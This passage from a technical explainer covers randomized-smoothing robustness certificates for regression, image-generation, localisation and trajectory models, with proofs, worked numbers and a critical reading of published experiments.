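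Taking the median of each coordinate can produce an output unlike any the base model returns. If a model returns (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) equally often, the median of every coordinate is 0. Separate limits on thousands of pixels are also a poor measure of whether two pictures look alike. Kumar and Goldstein instead certify the whole output at once, using any distance that is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality.

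Their method, center smoothing, finds the smallest ball in the output space that contains at least half of the noisy outputs and returns its centre. The bound has a short proof:

1. Let c be the centre at the original input. Find a radius ρ such that the ball of radius ρ around c contains more than a share Φ(d/σ) of the noisy outputs.
2. By the shift bound, the same ball still contains more than half of the noisy outputs after any perturbation of length up to d.
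3. Let c′ be the centre at the perturbed input. Its ball is the smallest that contains half of the outputs there, so its radius is at most ρ.
4. One ball contains more than half of these outputs and the other at least half, so the two must share at least one point. That point is within ρ of both centres, so c and c′ are at most 2ρ apart.

Finding the smallest ball exactly is computationally infeasible for a general distance. Kumar and Goldstein therefore use the sampled output with the smallest median distance to the rest as the centre. Any two points in the smallest ball are at most twice its radius apart, so a ball of twice that radius around any sampled output in it covers all the others in that ball. The ball around c′ can now have a radius of up to 2ρ, and the bound on the distance between the centres becomes ρ + 2ρ = 3ρ.

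The factor is larger for the perceptual distance LPIPS, which passes two images through a neural network and adds up the squared differences between their internal features. Squared differences violate the triangle inequality. For the points 0, 1 and 2 on a line, the squared distance is 1 for each step but 4 from 0 to 2. Squared distances satisfy a weaker rule, that the direct distance is at most twice the sum of the two steps. The ball around a sampled centre may then need a radius of 4ρ, and the last step of the proof gives 2 × (ρ + 4ρ) = 10ρ.

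This generality makes the bound looser. The table compares the limits for a single output whose noisy values are N(0, 1), ignoring sampling error. If the base model is linear, the true change is d/σ.

| d/σ | Mean, from the variance | Median | Center smoothing, 2ρ | Center smoothing, 3ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.48 | 2.22 |
| 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 2.04 | 3.05 |
| 1 | 1.31 | 1.00 | 2.82 | 4.23 |
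| 2 | 7.32 | 2.00 | 4.56 | 6.83 |

As the perturbation approaches zero, the center-smoothing bound falls only to 1.35, or 2.02 with the factor of 3. No method that works for every output distribution can bring the bound to zero. If half of the noisy outputs are near one picture and half near another, a ball around either group is equally small, and even a tiny perturbation can change which group the method chooses.

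### Faces and generated images

Kumar and Goldstein applied center smoothing to MTCNN, a pretrained face detector, on photographs of celebrities. They defined the distance between two boxes as 1 minus their overlap. For perturbations of length 0.1 to 0.5, with σ set to half the length, the median certified distance over 50 photographs was always below 0.2. So for at least half of the photographs, the smoothed box for the attacked version overlaps the smoothed box for the clean one by at least 80%. The guarantee may be weaker for the rest.

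To allow for sampling error in the centre, the procedure requires the ball to contain 55% of the outputs after the perturbation instead of 50%. At d/σ = 2, the ball must then contain 98.3% of the outputs before the perturbation, and allowing for the error in estimating this share from 10,000 samples raises it to 99.95%. All but about five of the 10,000 noisy boxes therefore had to lie within ρ of the centre. The certified distance is 3ρ, so certifying a distance of 0.2 requires a ρ of 0.067. The method succeeds here because the detector's boxes hardly move under this much noise.

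The image generator was BigGAN, which turns a list of 128 numbers into a picture of 128 × 128 pixels. The attacker perturbs the 128 numbers, and LPIPS measures the change in the picture. Kumar and Goldstein tested 50 random lists with perturbations of length 0.01 to 0.05, setting σ to the perturbation length or two thirds of it. They used 2,000 samples to choose the centre and 10,000 to certify it, which took about three minutes per list. The paper gives the allowance, which was 5 percentage points by default, as 0.8 here, but it cannot exceed 0.5, so this is probably a misprint for 0.08. The smoothed pictures looked much like the originals, but the certified distance rose faster with the perturbation than in the other experiments because of the factor of 10.

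They also compared center smoothing with a known bound for the mean of a vector of outputs, using the Euclidean distance between images. Center smoothing gave lower bounds at every perturbation size they tested. At d/σ = 2, the bound for the mean is 19.0 for handwritten digits, where the greatest possible distance is 28, and 37.7 for CIFAR-10 photographs, where it is 55. The bound for the mean is the same for every input, whereas center smoothing uses the outputs around each input.

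### When noise spoils the input

Smoothing works badly if the noise hides what the model is supposed to measure. An image-quality model, for example, predicts how people would rate a picture, and added noise makes every picture look worse. *Stochastic BIQA* (2024) smooths such a model with the median and trains a denoiser to restore each noisy picture before the model scores it. *FS-IQA* (Shumitskaya, Vatolin and Antsiferova, 2025) adds the noise to the network's internal features instead of the picture.

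They compared the methods on photographs with human ratings, averaging over three quality models. With noise of σ = 0.25 on the picture, the correlation between predicted and human ratings was 0.38, whether they combined the scores with a mean, a trimmed mean or a median. The trained denoiser raised it to 0.80, and noise of the same σ on the features gave 0.91. But the comparison does not hold the guarantee fixed. A σ of 0.25 means something different for features than for pixels, so the methods may protect against perturbations of very different lengths.

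Ordinary smoothing only requires running the model, but the method of Shumitskaya and colleagues also needs the Jacobian of the network that computes the features, to translate a change in the features into a change in the picture. It also assumes that the features change linearly with the picture. Unless the error of that approximation is bounded, the resulting radius is an estimate rather than the guarantee that ordinary smoothing gives, as with the VAE bound of Camuto and colleagues. The main gain is speed, because each picture passes through the large part of the network only once. Computing a smoothed score without a certificate takes 33 milliseconds instead of 7.4 seconds, though adding a certificate raises this to 6.9 seconds.

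### When the base model is itself random

All of these proofs also hold when the base model makes its own random draws. We make a fresh draw for each noisy copy, and every probability is then taken over both the added noise and the model's draws. For any set of outputs, the probability that the model's output falls in the set is still a fixed function of the input, with values between 0 and 1, so the shift bound applies as before.

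Smoothing the earlier example, f(x) = 2x + 0.1η, with σ = 0.1 gives normal outputs with a standard deviation of 0.224, so the median moves by at most 2.24d. For a tolerance of 0.5, the certified radius is 0.22. The base model's input margin at ε = 0.9, with independent draws, was only 0.16.

The radius is larger because smoothing removes the randomness. The median over all draws is a fixed function of the input, so the certificate has no probability level ε and does not cover a single draw from the base model. (An estimate of the median still varies slightly with the noisy copies used.) A smoothed VAE would likewise return one combined reconstruction instead of a random one, which does not suit a system that relies on sampling.

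### Predicted paths

Recent work often tests these methods on models that predict where pedestrians or cars will go. Bahari, Saadatnejad and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Human Trajectory Prediction*, compared mean and median smoothing on pedestrians. Predicted positions have no natural range, so for the mean they clipped predictions to the range of those on the training data. The median gave considerably smaller bounds, as expected from the two formulas.

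With median smoothing and perturbations up to length 0.1, the average final-position error of the most accurate model tested rose only from 1.12 to 1.14 metres. The certified worst-case error was 2.07 metres. The published algorithm takes the percentiles directly from 100 noisy copies and omits the allowance for sampling error that Chiang and colleagues add, so these limits are less certain than the word "certified" suggests.

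Many path models return several possible paths. Bahari and colleagues certify only the one closest to the path the pedestrian actually took. *TrajRS* (2026) reduces the problem to a yes/no question, either whether the best predicted path stays within a set distance of the true path or whether all the predicted paths do. It then certifies the answer as if it were a class label. Both approaches need the true path, so they can score a model on recorded data but cannot certify its predictions while a car is driving.

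In *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction*, Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026) measured errors under attack instead of proving limits. They tested path-prediction models with random outputs, averaging the predictions over 20 noisy copies of the input. On recordings of German roundabouts, an attack that shifted a car's past positions by at most 0.25 metres raised one model's average error from 0.12 to 4.99 metres. Smoothing with position noise of 0.25 metres cut the error under attack to 1.41 metres but raised the error without an attack to 0.34 metres. On data from a driving simulator, smoothing reduced the same model's error under attack only from 0.66 to 0.64 metres.

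Averaging also merges alternatives, such as turning now and waiting, into a path that no driver would take. To keep the alternatives separate, Figueiredo and colleagues cluster the noisy predictions and average within each cluster. The smoothed model then returns one of these averages at random, with probability proportional to its cluster's size. Because the output is still random, the certificate again includes a probability.

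They tested this on 200 simulator recordings in which one car might turn across another's path. The second car went ahead only if the smoothed model gave a probability above 95% that the first would wait. Both cars went in 7.5% of cases with ordinary mean smoothing and in 2.5% with clusters. The drop reflects greater caution, but the rate doesn't show how often the second car waited unnecessarily. In a simulated drone flight with two routes around the obstacles, the drone crashed in 36 of 100 runs with the base model, 41 with a smoothed model that averaged across the routes, and 10 with the clustered one.

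The proof for clusters holds only if the boundaries between them are the same for the clean and the attacked input. The algorithm draws these boundaries from noisy copies of the input it receives, which may already have been attacked. To keep the guarantee, a system would have to fix the boundaries in advance for the whole neighbourhood of an input. For the drone, each certificate also covers only one of the many control decisions in a flight.

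## How is a regression model certified with a chosen acceptance probability?

Most smoothing certificates for continuous outputs bound how far the output can move under a perturbation of a given size. But users often know which outputs they can accept and how often the model has to produce one, and want to find how large a perturbation the model can withstand. *RS-Reg*, by Rekavandi and colleagues (posted in 2024, published in 2025), provides a certificate for this case.

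For each input x, the user declares an acceptance region for every output coordinate, usually all values within some tolerance of a centre. Let F be the model, including any random draws it makes, and let Aᵢ be the region for coordinate i. In the definition by Rekavandi and colleagues, F is robust with probability P up to an input radius R if, for every perturbation with ‖δ‖ ≤ R and every coordinate i,

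Pr(F(x + δ)ᵢ lies in Aᵢ) ≥ P.

Pr stands for probability here because P is the level the user chooses. P has the same role as ε in (r, ε)-robustness. "For every" is again outside the probability, so the attacker chooses δ before the model makes its draws.

### A fixed centre and separate coordinates

(r, ε)-robustness compares two random outputs, so it depends on how we pair them. An acceptance region is fixed, so there is no pairing to choose, and only the attacked run's noise counts against the model, as in the central comparison that Camuto and colleagues used for the VAE. For the one-dimensional example f(x) = 2x + 0.1η, with the region 2x ± 0.5 and P = 0.9, the largest radius is 0.19, up from 0.16 when comparing two independent runs.

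The definition also treats each output coordinate separately, whereas (r, ε)-robustness uses one distance for the whole output. Suppose a model predicts a position in three dimensions and each coordinate lands in its region with probability 0.9. If the three coordinates fail on different runs, the whole position is acceptable only 70% of the time. In general, if each of t coordinates is acceptable with probability P, the whole output is guaranteed to be acceptable with probability at least 1 − t(1 − P). For ten coordinates at P = 0.9, this bound is zero.

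A user who needs the whole output to be acceptable can require a higher acceptance probability for each coordinate, about 0.967 in three dimensions. It is usually better to certify the single event that all three coordinates are acceptable. Rekavandi and colleagues mention that their method allows such grouping, but they work with single coordinates for simplicity.

### The input radius

The radius follows from the Gaussian shift bound. We write p for the probability that one run of the base model, with noise of standard deviation σ added to the input, gives an output in the acceptance region.

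1. "The output lands in the region" is a yes/no property of the noisy input, with probability p when the noise is centred on x. If the base model is random, its own draws count towards p too.
2. After a perturbation of length d, the shift bound guarantees this property a probability of at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ).
3. The user needs this to be at least P, which means Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ ≥ Φ⁻¹(P).

Solving for d gives the certified radius

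R = σ(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(P)).

If the output has several coordinates, the certified radius is the smallest of their radii. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, the radius is 0.25 × 2.33 = 0.58 at P = 0.5 and 0.25 × (2.33 − 1.28) = 0.26 at P = 0.9. The table gives other values for σ = 0.25.

| Acceptance probability p under noise | P = 0.5 | P = 0.8 | P = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.32 | 0.11 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.26 |
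| 0.999 | 0.77 | 0.56 | 0.45 |

The tolerance enters the formula only through p, since a wider region contains more of the noisy outputs. The region can therefore have any shape, and the user can measure errors in any way. If p is below P, the formula gives a negative radius. Rekavandi and colleagues suggest reducing σ in that case, which usually raises p but also shrinks the formula's leading factor.

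If each coordinate of a three-dimensional position has p = 0.99, then all three are acceptable with probability at least 0.97. Certifying this joint event at P = 0.9 gives a radius of at least 0.15, while certifying each coordinate separately at 0.967 gives 0.12.

In practice, p has to be estimated from samples. Rekavandi and colleagues count how many noisy outputs land in the region and compute a Clopper–Pearson lower limit, the smallest p still compatible with that count at the chosen confidence level. This limit is valid for any number of samples and any distribution of outputs, because each output is counted only as inside or outside the region.

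Like other smoothing certificates, the radius covers the base model only when fresh noise is added to the attacked input. Rekavandi and colleagues nevertheless present it as a certificate for the base model itself.

### Why one half is a special case

At P = 0.5, Φ⁻¹(P) is zero and the radius becomes σΦ⁻¹(p), the classifier radius of Cohen and colleagues. The radii match because we can turn any regression model into a two-class classifier by labelling each output "accepted" or "rejected". After smoothing, the label stays "accepted" while the acceptance probability exceeds one half.

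The two certificates have the same radius. The smoothed classifier returns the majority label from many noisy runs, and that label stays the same throughout the radius. But the regression model in the definition may run only once, and near the edge of the radius almost half of its runs can produce an unacceptable output.

Combining runs also helps in regression. If more than half of the noisy outputs lie in an interval, so does their median. In the example, the exact median is therefore certain to stay in the acceptance region for every perturbation shorter than 0.58. Rekavandi and colleagues first tried the average, which was much harder to certify.

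### One extreme output

Suppose the acceptance region for an age estimate runs from 27.5 to 32.5. If the model outputs 30 for 49 noisy copies and 1,000 for one, the average is 49.4, which is far outside the region. A single output can move the average any distance if it is extreme enough, so statisticians say that the average has a breakdown point of zero. A majority vote doesn't have this weakness, because each copy counts as one vote however extreme its output is.

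*RS-Reg* describes two attempts to solve the problem. One uses the approximately normal distribution of the average of many independent outputs. If the outputs under attack have a mean inside the region, their average will almost certainly be inside it too. But Rekavandi and colleagues point out that this gives no radius, because nobody knows how the mean depends on the perturbation.

The other result in *RS-Reg* assumes that every output lies in a known range. Suppose ages run from 0 to 100 and the accepted outputs average 30. A rejected output can exceed that average by at most 70, so the overall average stays at or below 32.5 as long as no more than 2.5/70, or about 3.6%, of the outputs are rejected. If an attack raises the rejection rate to 10%, a single run is still acceptable 90% of the time, but the guaranteed probability that the average is acceptable falls towards zero as the number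 of copies grows. *RS-Reg* compensates with a "discount", which gives the average a wider acceptance region than the base model.

### Trimming the extremes

In 2024, Rekavandi, Farokhi and colleagues, in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized α-Smoothing for Regression Models*, removed the need for a known range. Their method, α-smoothing, sorts the outputs of n noisy copies, discards a share α from each end, and averages the rest. With α = 0 this is the ordinary average, and as α approaches one half it becomes the median that Chiang and colleagues used. The guarantee has a short proof:

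1. Let m be the number of outputs that the method discards from each end, which is αn rounded to a whole number.
2. Suppose at most m of the n outputs are outside the acceptance interval. In the worst case, they are all on the same side, and trimming still removes every one of them.
3. The remaining outputs all lie in the interval, so their average does too.
4. If each output is acceptable with probability q, the number of rejected outputs follows a binomial distribution with n trials and probability 1 − q. The trimmed average is therefore acceptable with at least the probability that this number is m or less.

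If a model is run on 50 noisy copies of an input and each output is acceptable with probability 0.9, trimming 15% means discarding eight outputs from each end. The probability that at most eight outputs are unacceptable is 0.94. Trimming 20% discards ten from each end and raises the guaranteed probability to 0.99. Without trimming, all 50 outputs must be acceptable, which has probability 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005.

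Too little trimming is worse than using a single run. In this example, trimming improves on the single-run level of 0.9 starting at eight outputs, or 15%. Rekavandi and colleagues calculate that the improvement starts once α reaches 13.6%, but 13.6% of 50 rounds to seven outputs, and the chance of seven or fewer rejections is only 0.88. As a rule of thumb, α should be somewhat larger than the share of outputs an attack can push outside the region.

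To find the radius, we first find the value of q for which the guarantee equals P. The certified radius is then

R = σ(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)).

Trimming helps because q can be well below P. The next table uses the earlier values σ = 0.25, p = 0.99 and P = 0.9.

| What the system returns | Required q under attack | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| One noisy run | 0.90 | 0.26 |
| Average of 50 copies, no trimming | 0.998 | none |
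| Average of 50 copies, 20% trimmed from each end | 0.86 | 0.32 |
| Average of 50 copies, 35% trimmed from each end | 0.71 | 0.44 |
| Exact median | 0.50 | 0.58 |

On this measure, more trimming is always better. But trimming all the way to the median can reduce accuracy, because an average of more outputs varies less when there are no extreme values. The bound also underestimates how well light trimming works, because it assumes that a single rejected output left in the average ruins it, and many real outliers are too mild to do that.

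This bound holds for any n, so a system that combines only ten noisy copies gets a guarantee for the prediction it returns rather than for an ideal average over infinitely many copies.

Rekavandi and colleagues first checked the method on a formula with two inputs, f(x) = 10 sin(2x₁) + 2(x₂ − 2)³, at 25 points. They drew random perturbations inside the certified radii and combined five noisy outputs with α = 0.35. Almost all the predictions were acceptable, well above the required proportion of P = 0.8. This is a weak test, because random perturbations are rarely the worst. With five outputs, trimming 35% removes two from each end, so the method returned the median.

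### Locating a camera

In their main experiment, Rekavandi and colleagues tested DSAC* on three scenes from Cambridge Landmarks, a collection of outdoor photographs. DSAC* takes a photograph of a known place and works out where the camera was. A robot or self-driving car could use such a system to find its own position.

| Scene | Images | Tolerance | P | Noise σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great Court | 760 | 5 m | 0.8 | 0.05 |
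| King's College | 343 | 1 m | 0.8 | 0.08 |
| St Mary Church | 530 | 5 m | 0.9 | 0.1 |

They used 100 noisy copies of each image to estimate p and ten to make each prediction, with α = 0.35. Trimming 35% of ten outputs, rounded up, removes four from each end and leaves the middle two, so the prediction was again the ordinary median.

They scored the system by its certified median error. For each image, they took the distance between the predicted and true positions, adding 1.5 metres if the certified radius was smaller than the perturbation size tested, and then took the median over the images. Trimming gave a lower error than the base model at every perturbation size in all three scenes. In Great Court, it did about as well as *RS-Reg*, which needed a 200% discount on the acceptance region to get those results.

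Most images along the camera's path had a positive radius. Those with a small radius or none tended to have poor lighting, an unusual perspective or something blocking the view. Every image whose predicted position was off the path had a negative radius. This suggests that the radius could be used to flag unreliable predictions, though it wasn't tested for that purpose.

The certified median error doesn't limit the error under attack. The 1.5-metre penalty for an image without a certificate is fixed and doesn't depend on how far an attack could move the prediction. In Great Court and St Mary Church, the prediction for an image with a valid certificate may be off by up to 5 metres in each coordinate, which is more than the penalty.

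The radii are also small. With 100 samples and the confidence level of this experiment, the lower limit for p can't exceed 0.986, even if every noisy output is acceptable. The largest possible radius in Great Court is therefore 0.088 with trimming and 0.068 without. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, a perturbation of length 0.088 can change one pixel by 22 of its 255 steps, or all of the picture's about 410,000 pixels equally by much less than one step each.

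The confidence level was only 75%, compared with 99.9% in Cohen and colleagues' work, and it applied to each coordinate separately. For any one coordinate, p could be overestimated for up to a quarter of the images. In a separate test on 50 images from Great Court, Rekavandi and colleagues found that raising the confidence level or using fewer samples to estimate p reduced the radii, as the theory predicts. Using 20 or 30 copies for each prediction instead of ten made little difference.

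### Where should the acceptance region have its centre?

The definition centres the region on the true value y. The α-smoothing paper uses the same definition but also tells users to centre the region on f(x), the base model's output on the clean input. Zhang and Frank instead use the smoothed model's clean prediction, because users see it and, unlike the true value, it is known when a system is in use.

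One of their test photographs shows how much the choice can matter. The person is 26, the base model's estimate is 26.55, and the smoothed estimate at σ = 0.06 is 28.24. With a tolerance of five years, the three possible regions are:

| Centre | Accepted ages | What the certificate rules out | Available for new inputs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| True age | 21.00–31.00 | A wrong answer | No |
| Base model's clean estimate | 21.55–31.55 | A departure from the base model's answer | Yes |
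| Smoothed model's clean estimate | 23.24–33.24 | A change in the answer the user sees | Yes |

An attacked estimate of 22 falls in the first two regions, although the user's answer has moved by more than six years. An estimate of 32 falls only in the last region, although it is six years from the truth. A region around the true age suits a benchmark, where the labels are known and accuracy matters, while one around the base model's answer makes sense when other parts of a system depend on that answer.

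Zhang and Frank's choice is the natural one for stability in use, because a region around f(x) can fail for reasons unrelated to an attack. Suppose the base model's clean estimate is 30, but noise makes faces look older, so the noisy estimates average 34 with a standard deviation of one year. With a tolerance of 2.5 years, only 7% of the noisy estimates fall in the region around 30, so there is no certificate, even though the smoothed estimate may be very stable around 34.

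Halving the tolerance turns a certificate around f(x) into one around the smoothed prediction, but with a smaller radius. This works because if the clean and attacked smoothed predictions both lie within 2.5 years of f(x), they lie within five years of each other. For predictions that vary from run to run, the probability also drops from P to 2P − 1.

A system could centre the α-smoothing region on the smoothed prediction by computing that prediction from one batch of noisy copies, fixing the region around it, and estimating p from a fresh batch. The certificate would be valid because the shift bound holds for any fixed region. Zhang and Frank say that simply moving the centre to the smoothed prediction would break the guarantee, since the centre would then be random and the proof requires a region independent of the samples used to estimate p. This is a problem if the same copies determine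 both the centre and p, but using separate batches avoids it. Cohen and colleagues separate their samples in this way when they guess the top class before certifying it, and Kumar and Goldstein do the same for center smoothing. Zhang and Frank did not try this version of α-smoothing in their comparisons.

### A radius from the variance

Zhang and Frank's own method certifies the exact mean of the noisy outputs and uses no acceptance probability. Because their base models are deterministic, this mean is a fixed function of the input. The method uses the variance C of the outputs, which reflects how far apart they are, while α-smoothing uses only whether each output is inside the region.

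The radius comes from the earlier variance bound, under which the mean moves by at most √C times the standard deviation of the density ratio. We can calculate that standard deviation directly. Let T be the component of the noise along the perturbation, which is normal with standard deviation σ. For a perturbation of length d, the density ratio is

e^(dT/σ² − d²/(2σ²)).

Its average is 1. The average of its square is e^(−d²/σ²) × e^(2d²/σ²) = e^(d²/σ²), so its variance is e^(d²/σ²) − 1. To keep the change in the mean below a tolerance r, we need

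√C × √(e^(d²/σ²) − 1) < r.

Squaring both sides, dividing by C and taking logarithms gives d²/σ² < ln(1 + r²/C), so the certified radius is

R = σ√ln(1 + r²/C).

With σ = 0.25, a standard deviation of one year and a tolerance of 2.5 years, the radius is 0.25 × √ln 7.25, or 0.35. Doubling the tolerance raises the radius only to 0.45, because the logarithm grows slowly.

Nobody can improve this formula without more information about the model, because the bound is exact for a base model whose output rises in proportion to the density ratio, and therefore exponentially in the direction of the attack. Zhang and Frank describe this worst case as the counterpart of the half-space classifier. Few real models behave like this, so measuring a property of the model that rules it out can tighten the bound.

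### Adding the gradient

They therefore also estimate the gradient of the smoothed model at the clean input. If G is its length, we can split the output into a linear part with slope G and a remainder. The linear part accounts for σ²G² of the variance and moves by at most G per unit of perturbation. The remainder has variance C − σ²G², and since it has no linear trend, we can also remove the linear part of the density ratio, which has variance d²/σ². The mean then moves by at most

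√(C − σ²G²) × √(e^(d²/σ²) − 1 − d²/σ²) + Gd.

The bound needs only the length of the gradient, not its direction. Setting it equal to r and solving numerically gives the radius.

For example, a linear age estimator with slope 4 and input noise of σ = 0.25 produces estimates with a standard deviation of one year. For a tolerance of 2.5 years, the true radius of its smoothed mean is 2.5/4 = 0.625.

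| Certificate | Radius |
|---|---|
| One noisy run, P = 0.9 | 0.24 |
| Variance only | 0.35 |
| α-smoothing with 500 copies and 49% trimming, P = 0.9 | 0.54 |
| Variance and gradient | 0.625 |

Here a certificate based on the variance alone is worse than α-smoothing, because it must hold for the exponential worst case. Once we know the gradient, it accounts for all the variance, leaving none for the remainder, so the radius is exact.

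As the gradient grows, the radius can first shrink and then increase. With the variance fixed at 1, gradients of 0, 2 and 4 give radii of 0.38, 0.35 and 0.625. The gradient of 2 gives the smallest radius of the three because it is close to the gradient of the exponential worst case. Since the gradient has to be estimated from samples, Zhang and Frank compute an interval for its length and use the value in it that gives the smallest radius.

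When the output has a known range, the calculation can also use that range and the mean. The worst-case model must then be found numerically, but this search provably involves a function of only one variable, however many pixels the input has.

### Digits and ages

Zhang and Frank compared their method with α-smoothing on three simple functions of two inputs, using ten points and two tolerances for each. The version of their method that uses variance and gradient had a larger mean radius than α-smoothing in all six cases. The gap was small for a quadratic bowl at the looser tolerance (0.250 against 0.231) and large for a function with two plateaus (0.448 against 0.186).

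The test on rotated digits was to estimate the rotation to within 10 degrees. Each method used the noise level that gave it the largest mean radius. Over 100 digits, the full method, which uses the variance, gradient, mean and range, reached a mean radius of 0.210, compared with 0.120 for α-smoothing. The full method had the larger radius on 94 digits, and α-smoothing could not certify six of the digits. The full method both gave an answer within 10 degrees of the truth and certified a radius of at least 0.15 for 95% of the digits, while α-smoothing did so for 39%.

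For age estimation on 100 photographs, with a tolerance of six years, the mean certified radius was 2.152 for the full method and 0.817 for α-smoothing, which gave no certificate for 59 photographs. The full method had the larger radius on 76 photographs, by 1.83 on average, and α-smoothing had the larger radius on the other 24, by 0.23 on average.

The results depend heavily on the amount of noise. The table gives the mean radius at each level.

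| Noise σ | Digits, full method | Digits, α-smoothing | Ages, full method | Ages, α-smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 0.078 | 0.120 | 0.126 | 0.097 |
| 0.12 | 0.068 | 0.049 | 0.239 | 0.100 |
| 0.25 | 0.081 | 0.002 | 0.617 | 0.147 |
| 0.50 | 0.156 | 0.000 | 1.520 | 0.526 |
| 0.75 | 0.207 | 0.000 | 2.152 | 0.817 |

On digits with little noise, α-smoothing is better than Zhang and Frank's method. It fails with heavy noise because it requires more than half of the individual outputs to land in the region. Zhang and Frank's method requires only a stable mean, and a mean can be stable even when the individual outputs vary widely. Heavy noise can also move the typical output away from f(x), the centre of the region, which may explain part of the gap.

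Choosing the noise level by radius alone favours very noisy inputs. In the age test, σ = 0.75 is three quarters of the full brightness range, and Zhang and Frank report that the smoothed model's error rises with the noise. The base model was already off by 6.73 years on average, more than the tolerance. A certificate around the model's own prediction can hold despite such errors, because it concerns stability, not accuracy.

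### Two meanings of 0.9

Both methods ran at a "success probability" of 0.9, but the number means something different for each. For α-smoothing it is the acceptance probability P. Under any given attack within the radius, at least 90% of predictions land in the region, and the rest may not. For Zhang and Frank's method it is a confidence level, so at most 10% of certificates should be false. If a certificate is true, no attack within the radius can move the exact mean beyond the tolerance. If it is false, some attack may succeed every time. (α-smoothing has a separate confidence level for its estimate of p.)

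The mismatch makes the two guarantees hard to compare, but it doesn't explain the difference in radius. With 49% trimming and 500 copies, lowering P from 0.9 to 0.5 would add only about 0.07σ to a radius, or 0.05 at σ = 0.75. Raising the confidence level of Zhang and Frank's method from 90% to 95% lowered its mean radius on digits by only 0.003, from 0.210 to 0.207.

### Approximate confidence intervals

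A more serious difference is that the confidence intervals for the variance and gradient are asymptotic: they treat the estimates as normally distributed, which becomes accurate only as the number of samples grows. The Clopper–Pearson limit for p doesn't rely on this approximation. Zhang and Frank acknowledge the limitation but argue that the approximation is good with 10,000 samples. At that sample size, the radius computed for one digit was within 5% of its long-run value.

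The gradient is especially hard to estimate for photographs, which have 12,288 input values at the resolution used. For the 26-year-old's photograph, the reference values from 10,000 samples are a variance of 0.97 and a squared gradient length, G², of 769. But the variance can't be smaller than σ²G², which is 2.77 here, so at least one of the values must be badly wrong. The variance formula without the gradient gives exactly the reported radius of 0.109.

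On ages, the method outperforms α-smoothing even without the gradient, with a mean radius of 1.651, about twice that of α-smoothing. On digits, it outperforms α-smoothing only with the gradient. The version without the gradient has a mean radius of 0.090, compared with 0.120 for α-smoothing.

Attacks on the smoothed digit model at σ = 0.5 give a rough check of the certificates' accuracy. Attacks succeeded within the search limit on 82 digits and needed a perturbation 3.4 times the certified radius on average, so most certificates were cautious. The attacks broke two certificates, and in the worse case succeeded at only 0.39 times the certified radius.

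## How should the output distance, the radius and the probability be chosen?

The proofs behind these certificates hold for any tolerance and probability level, so a certificate can be true but worthless. For example, the Euclidean distance between two images of 784 pixels with brightness between 0 and 1 is never more than 28. With a tolerance of r = 28, every model that outputs such images is therefore (r, ε)-robust to every perturbation, even a model that outputs random dots.

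### The scale of the outputs

Barrett and colleagues used r = 8 in their tests on MNIST digits. To judge that number, we need the length of a typical digit image, measured like any other Euclidean distance. MNIST pixels have a mean of 0.13 and a standard deviation of 0.31, so the average squared pixel value is 0.13² + 0.31² = 0.113. With 784 pixels, the typical length is

√(784 × 0.113) = 9.4.

A tolerance of 8 is 85% of a typical digit's length. Completely erasing a digit changes the image by exactly the digit's length, so a blank image is just outside the tolerance for a typical digit and inside it for a thin digit with a length below 8.

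It also helps to compare r with the error of a model that has learned nothing about individual inputs. A model that always outputs the average MNIST image has a typical error of at most √(784 × 0.31²) = 8.7. A useful tolerance should be well below 8.7, so 8 is too large.

The next table shows how stricter tolerances change the proved margin in the earlier worked example, a VAE with Lipschitz constants of 5, a ten-number code, a noise norm of 0.1 and ε = 0.5.

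| Output radius r | Share of a typical digit's length | Pixels that can switch from black to white | Proved margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 85% | 64 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 43% | 16 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 21% | 4 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 11% | 1 | none |

This table understates the model's robustness because the decoder's final sigmoid lowers its true Lipschitz constant to at most 1.25. With that correction, the model has a margin of 0.22 at r = 2, which is a much more useful guarantee.

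The radius needs a similar check against the distances between inputs in the dataset. Cullen and colleagues point out that a certified radius of 2 means little by itself, because all or none of the dataset's other inputs may lie within that distance.

### Tolerances with a plain meaning

A tolerance is easier to judge when the output has a unit. If a delivery robot has half a metre of clearance on each side, half a metre is the natural tolerance for its position. Two of the three camera-localisation tests use a tolerance of five metres. A certificate for that distance would be useless to the robot but good enough for an app that only needs to find the right street.

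Zhang and Frank allowed an output distance of six years for age estimates, which may suit an advertiser who wants to tell teenagers from pensioners, but not a shop that has to tell a 17-year-old from an 18-year-old. Their limit of 10 degrees for the rotation of a digit is fairly demanding, since a model that always gives the same answer is off by 90 degrees on average if the rotations are spread evenly around the circle.

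### Which distance matches the harm?

Barrett and colleagues chose Euclidean distance because earlier theory on VAEs used it and because it corresponds to a common way of training them. Neither reason concerns which changes in the output a user would consider harmful.

A small output distance can hide a harmful change, as Buğday, Saeys and Peck (2026) show in *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations*. They attacked networks that turn raw scanner data into images of knees and brains. Perturbations too faint to see made a short white line appear in the middle of the image. For one network on brain scans, the clean and attacked images had an average structural similarity of 0.98, where 1 means identical. Buğday and colleagues conclude that neither structural similarity nor two measures based on pixel differences can reliably detect such false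 details. The line is only a stand-in for disease, but a false line in a knee scan could look like a tear.

Euclidean distance can fail to separate harmful changes to an image from harmless ones. Suppose a false line covers 60 pixels of a 320 × 320 image and changes each by 0.5. The distance is √(60 × 0.25) = 3.9. Brightening the whole image by three of its 255 brightness steps, which no doctor would mind, gives a distance of about 3.8. A tolerance that rules out the line with any real margin would also rule out the brightening.

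One remedy is to measure the largest Euclidean change within any patch of, say, 20 × 20 pixels. If the line fits inside one patch, its distance is still 3.9, while the distance for the brightening falls to 0.24. This distance obeys the triangle inequality, so center smoothing could certify a bound on it.

Other distances ignore some changes. For some of their tests, Kumar and Goldstein used a total variation distance for images, which compares the differences between neighbouring pixels. (It is unrelated to the total variation distance between probability distributions.) Adding the same brightness to every pixel gives an image at distance zero from the original. This suits users who care about edges, but not a radiologist who uses brightness to tell tissues apart.

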